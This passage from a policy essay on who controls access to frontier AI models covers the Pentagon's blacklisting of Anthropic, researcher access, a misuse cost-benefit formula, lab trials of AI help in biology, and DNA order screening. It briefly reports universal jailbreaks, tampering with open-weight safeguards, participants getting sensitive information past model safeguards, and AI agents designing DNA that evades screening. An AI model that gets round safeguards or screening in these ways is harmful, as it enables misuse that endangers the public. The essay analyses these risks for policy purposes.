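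On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic,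 as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk, whatever its motives, if it can "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as a measure against sabotage and deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

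On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November, so the designation stands for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

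Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than the word "gatekeeper" implies. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The system gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Its two prohibitions therefore depended on the customer's good faith, much like the licence on a downloaded model.

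The appeals court found that Anthropic also has control through training, because it shapes each new version of Claude and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that needs regular updates still depends on the developer, even if the developer has no control over the version already installed. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

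This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a software company's managers. It justifies buying from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and Anthropic had offered to help with. It does less to justify penalties beyond ending the contract. Anthropic's experience also suggests that structured access can restrain governments less than Shevlane hoped. A provider can refuse a government only as long as the courts protect it from retaliation or no other provider will agree to the work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

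### Countries that depend on American models

The order of 12 June cut off foreign customers who had broken no rule and had no vote in the country that issued it. Axios reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models after the controls ended, although it was also working with Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing abroad. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, leaders at the G7 summit that June talked of "tech sovereignty", the idea that a country shouldn't have to rely on American companies. They also knew they couldn't simply do without the best models.

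Open weights protect customers against this. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the Commerce Department decides. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, which makes open release risky when a model is dangerous but is what such a customer wants. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models will be an attractive back-up for some purposes, particularly when they are open. American restrictions meant to keep a capability away from China's government could therefore bring Chinese developers more users.

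Open-weight models only partly make up for losing access to the best closed models. They are still some months behind, and Leicht points out that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or chips. A country that relies on downloaded Chinese models also depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing better ones. If they stop, it can keep the copy it has, but a two-year-old model may be little use against attackers with a new one.

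Foreign governments also depend on American permission to check the models their citizens use. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so delaying its work could also leave American users less safe.

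### What researchers can't do through an API

An API lets outside researchers ask a model questions, but it usually hides how the model produces its answers. Much of the best evidence about safeguards therefore comes from open-weight models. Two experiments, for example, would have been impossible through an ordinary API. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 models that anyone can download, and Rosati and colleagues found a weakness in data filtering by rewriting the weights of two published models.

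Some defences against misuse make research harder still. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning to hinder distillation, but this also makes it harder to check whether the model's stated reasons match its behaviour. Classifiers that block questions about jailbreaks or viruses can also block people who study those subjects. A provider can also change or retire a model before another team has repeated an experiment on it. In June 2026, a government order interrupted all outside work on Fable 5 for 19 days.

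*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Shevlane suggests that approved researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. But the company being examined chooses the examiners, so a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about getting access again. The public will also never hear about the studies a company turned down.

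### Ways to oversee a gatekeeper

Several kinds of oversight are possible, and they address different failures:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent access board | A company or officials choose partners by unpublished criteria | Whoever pays or appoints the board can influence it |
| Audits | Nobody outside can check a provider's claims about its safeguards | An audit covers one moment, and the company may control what the auditor sees |
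| Right of appeal | Providers wrongly refuse legitimate users | Impostors can appeal too |
| Guaranteed researcher access | Companies choose who studies them | More people get close to the weights |
| Statutory rules | Careless providers and secret orders | Laws are slow to pass and stop at the border |

An access board would take decisions about who can use a model away from the people who profit from its use. The closest existing example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. Its rulings on those posts bind Meta, but its advice on general policy doesn't. Shevlane imagines a central service that would host many developers' models and use a common standard to decide who gets access to each. This would help university laboratories that can't afford to run a secure API. But with many models in one place, a single theft or government order could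 reach all of them.

Audits matter most for claims that users can't check. Government testers already do some of this work, but the public may hear of their findings only through the company. For example, Anthropic itself announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. An auditor that published its own report would be more convincing. An audit could also have caught Grok's weakness before users did, but someone would still have needed the authority to make xAI fix it.

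An appeal is the simplest remedy, since it needs only a person who can review a refusal and reverse it. American rules on dangerous pathogens already allow appeals. Scientists must pass an FBI check to work with listed germs and toxins, and they can appeal if the government refuses them.

Appeals let in some attackers. Suppose a verification scheme approves 760 of 950 defenders and 5 of 50 attackers. If half of the rejected defenders and a tenth of the rejected attackers then win their appeals, the scheme admits 95 more defenders and four or five more attackers, almost doubling the number of attackers with access. This is probably worthwhile for tools that find ordinary software flaws, but probably not for help with engineering viruses, where an appeal should involve a visit to the laboratory.

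Shevlane suggests that governments require companies to allow a minimum of study by outside researchers. A company could still keep its weights private by running the researchers' programs itself. The rule would have to stop companies from choosing only friendly researchers, perhaps by letting a university or a public research funder vet them.

A company can abandon any of these arrangements if they are voluntary, so they work best when backed by law. A law could also set minimum safeguards for hosted services. Shevlane compares this to the ban on selling alcohol to children, which makes the shop responsible for whom it serves. The law could bind the government as well as the companies. Officials might have to publish the criteria for trusted partners, give written reasons for any suspension, and convince a judge that the suspension is justified within, say, 14 days, or it would lapse. Anthropic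 has asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. The executive order of 2 June provides for none of these protections.

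## When restriction reduces misuse: a worked calculation

A weakness in one of the eight premises can cancel the strength of another, so testing them one at a time doesn't settle whether a restriction is worthwhile. A simple formula combines most of them. Until an unguarded equivalent of the model exists, the net benefit of restricting it is

*T* × [*N* × *H* × *b* × (1 − *e*) − *D*].

The values in this table are invented, and the two cases differ only in *H*:

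| Term | Meaning | Poor substitute | Good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | Months until an unguarded equivalent exists | 6 | 6 |
| *N* | Attempts at misuse per month | 200 | 200 |
| *H* | Extra harm per attempt beyond the best substitute | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| *b* | Share of attempts the provider blocks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *e* | Share of otherwise blocked misusers who get in by other routes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
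| *D* | Monthly cost of blocking legitimate defenders | $2 million | $2 million |
| | Result per month | $6.1 million gain | $1.19 million loss |
| | Result over the whole delay | $36.6 million gain | $7.14 million loss |

In the first case, 200 attempts a month would do $10 million more harm with the model than with the best substitute. The provider blocks 90% of them, which would prevent $9 million of that harm. But a tenth of the blocked misusers get in anyway, perhaps with a stolen account, so restriction prevents $8.1 million. Turning away defenders costs $2 million, so the net gain is $6.1 million a month.

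In the second case, misusers can get most of the same help elsewhere. Restriction prevents only $810,000 of harm a month and still costs $2 million, even though the provider's safeguards work as well as before. With these inputs, restriction breaks even when *H* is about $12,300.

In the second case, better safeguards can't make the restriction worthwhile. Even if the provider blocked every attempt and no misusers switched to other routes, it would prevent only $1 million of harm a month, half of what the restriction costs. If verified access for more defenders cut *D* to $500,000, the loss would become a gain of $310,000 a month. In the first case, the restriction would still produce a net gain of $500,000 a month if the provider blocked only half of the attempts and half of the blocked misusers then switched to other routes.

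*T* multiplies everything else, so a longer delay magnifies the restriction's effect, whether useful or harmful. The formula also relies on premise 2, since it treats safeguards on a published copy as blocking nobody.

### What the formula leaves out

Restriction can reduce the damage from attacks even after the delay ends, if defenders use the time to repair their software. The total should include that saving. In the second case, a lasting gain of more than $7.14 million would turn the loss into a benefit. But the defenders whom a provider turns away are often the ones who would have made the repairs, so the lasting gain tends to be small when *D* is high.

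Real inputs change from month to month. Suppose *H* starts at $50,000 and falls steadily to $5,000 over the six months as substitutes improve. It drops below the break-even point after about five months, so keeping the restriction for the sixth month would do more harm than good. Providers therefore need to keep reviewing a restriction after they impose it.

The formula leaves out harm by the gatekeeper. One could subtract a term for secret orders or unfair choices of partner, but their harm would be very hard to quantify. An average is also a poor measure of rare catastrophes, which matter most in biology.

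### Misusers who go elsewhere

A blocked misuser can give up, find another way into the same model or switch to a different tool. The term *e* represents those who find another way in. Because *H* counts only the harm beyond the best substitute, the formula treats everyone else as if they switched to that substitute. If some of them give up instead, restriction prevents more harm than the calculation shows.

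Switching also causes a harm that the formula leaves out. A provider that unknowingly serves a criminal can later find the requests in its records, close the account and warn the victims. It can do none of this once the criminal runs a model at home. This is the displacement argument against restriction. Gomes argues that without a supervised alternative, restriction moves people from services that someone can at least partly audit to informal channels, foreign providers and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run smaller models on ordinary computers.

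The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people get around bans on things they want, but employees trying to finish a report sooner are very different from ransomware gangs. Neither example measures the share of blocked attackers who switch tools.

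Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people under oversight, though not those set on avoiding it. Determined misusers are in that group, so the remedy probably works better for legitimate users who would otherwise leave. A provider can also keep more users by sending risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, because users who get some answer have less reason to leave.

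### Abusive images and software attacks

For sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent, *H* is close to zero for a new model because people already make such images with open-weight models. Withholding the weights of one more image model therefore prevents little. A company that hosts an image generator should still block these requests, because *D* is also close to zero when hardly anyone loses a legitimate use. A careless host can also raise *N*, as xAI did when it put an easy-to-use image tool next to the victims' photographs.

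Software attacks have a large *N* because criminals lose little when an attempt fails. Zhuo and colleagues give a reason to expect a larger *H* too. Criminals who break into networks have mostly made money from every victim in the same way, such as with ransomware. An AI agent could read each victim's files and work out how to get the most money from that victim.

Closed models are only months ahead of open-weight models at hacking, and *D* is large because defenders need mostly the same help as attackers, so the result depends on the task. Many models can find ordinary flaws, so that task resembles the case with a good substitute. Writing exploits resembled the case without one in April 2026, when Mythos Preview was well ahead of any model people could download. A gatekeeper that restricts exploit writing but gives open access to flaw finding would do better than one that treats all hacking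 alike.

### Pathogens

Attempts at biological attack are rare, and most fail. According to Astral Codex Ten, most classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum, don't scale. The worry is the rare attempt that uses a contagious agent.

Suppose someone tries this once every ten months, so that *N* is 0.1, and a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. If the model raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000, *H* is $100 million. With the other inputs unchanged, restriction gains $6.1 million a month, as in the first case above. But nobody can estimate such an increase to within a factor of ten, and if it is only 1 in 100,000, restriction loses $1.19 million a month, as in the second case.

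Even if restriction were worth it, it would usually seem to have achieved nothing. At this rate, more than half of six-month delays would pass without an attempt, and nearly every attempt would fail with or without the model. People reasonably pay more than their average loss to insure against something they couldn't recover from. For the same reason, a society might accept restriction even if its average net benefit were slightly negative.

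Defences are also slow to develop. Vaccines usually take years, so a delay of a few months brings little lasting benefit unless governments use the time for something quicker. The benefit of restriction therefore depends largely on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, and several research groups have tried to measure part of this.

### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat specialists on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Such a score doesn't show that a beginner could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

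One of the first studies to check was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results are little evidence of what people could do alone.

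*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run with the non-profit Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones.

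The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful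 than any single AI model.

The effect was smaller than predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. So few people in either group finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process, as an attacker would.

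*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates the initial interpretation of the result, which was that beginners lack practical skill that no chatbot can supply. It used participants' notebooks and conversations to re-examine the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method, so as many as 41% of the people who started correctly succeeded.

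That 41% may overstate the beginners' ability, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. But choosing the pieces is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice about it. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore probably a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

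Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, which carried out the reanalysis with RAND, also doubt that practical skill is a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The low completion rates in both groups are evidence against this, at least for people who start with almost no laboratory experience and have eight weeks to do the work.

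AI has helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours for problems such as virology troubleshooting. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better still, which suggests the beginners didn't use them well. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks.

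The same study also provides evidence about *b*. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But test questions about viruses can look like ordinary research, so a person openly planning a weapon might have had more trouble.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this research and conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks. It may help more with physical tasks as machines take over manual work. In experiments they describe, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. They also expect people with some university biology to gain more from AI than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Half of their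 participants came from biological fields, but those with more biology experience didn't benefit measurably more from AI when growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. None of the participants were experts, however. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now and repeat laboratory trials about every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in the real world.

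We can't get a value for *H* from these trials, because they measure a ratio and *H* depends on an absolute difference. If an attack has 2.5 chances in 10,000 of succeeding without AI, making it 1.4 times as likely adds 1 in 10,000, and restriction is the better choice in the example above. If it has 2.5 chances in 100,000, the same ratio adds 1 in 100,000, and restriction is the worse choice. The trials also compared AI with no AI, but a misuser shut out of a closed model can still download an open one, so *H* is the difference between those two models.

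### The gate at the DNA supplier

Someone who wants to build a virus usually also needs synthetic DNA, so the companies that make it can act as a second gatekeeper by checking what customers order and who they are. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, compares DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, such as laboratory equipment, and finds none as promising. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and around 70% of them are in the United States, China or the European Union.

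Many of the leading DNA synthesis companies have voluntarily screened orders for over a decade, but others don't screen. IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. Many people think that one supplier that doesn't screen makes the others' checks pointless, because a criminal will order from that supplier.

IFP disagrees, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities where drivers could buy it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. In IFP's model of a would-be attacker, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP therefore aims for 80%, and advises against publishing a list of suppliers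 that screen.

The effect of partial screening depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer picks among them at random. If a refused buyer can try again, five orders give a 67% chance of reaching at least one supplier that doesn't screen. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the buyer's chance of reaching one is 20%. Partial screening therefore works well only if suppliers report suspicious orders and the police act on the reports.

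AI models are closer to the weakest-link view. A refused prompt seldom leads to a police investigation, and anyone can find models that lack safeguards, because people publish them under names that make this clear. A careless DNA supplier also has to make each order separately, while anyone can use a single published model indefinitely. If 80% of AI developers kept their weights private, that would reduce misuse much less than if 80% of DNA suppliers screened their orders.

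Governments are starting to require screening of DNA orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the change in the United States and similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for a law. On 5 November the White House issued a policy instead. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA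 inside a laboratory must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. The policy may still influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to screen in order to sell to American customers, and IFP knows of a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

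AI also makes screening harder. Older systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues report that AI agents beat the typical expert at designing DNA that evades such checks. IFP replies that as long as many suppliers don't screen, an attacker doesn't need to evade screening, so getting more suppliers to screen should come first.

Good DNA screening would lower *H* for an AI model, because advice on building a virus is less useful to someone who can't get the material. It is also one of the few biological defences a government could put in place fairly quickly. But the American policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, eleven months after the White House issued it. That delay is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind.

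### Conditions under which restriction helps

During the delay, restriction prevents more harm than it causes if *N* × *H* × *b* × (1 − *e*) is larger than *D*. That is most likely when:

- People attempt the misuse often, or a single success would be catastrophic (*N* and *H*).
- The best model or tool that misusers can get elsewhere is much less useful to them (*H*).
- The provider recognises most misuse, including harmful tasks that users have split into innocent-looking parts (*b*).
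- Few misusers get in with stolen accounts, through resellers or through another provider of the same ability (*e*).
- Legitimate defenders can get access before they need it, including small organisations and independent researchers (*D*).
- The delay is long enough for defenders to finish repairs or for governments to bring in other controls, so that some of the benefit lasts (*T*).
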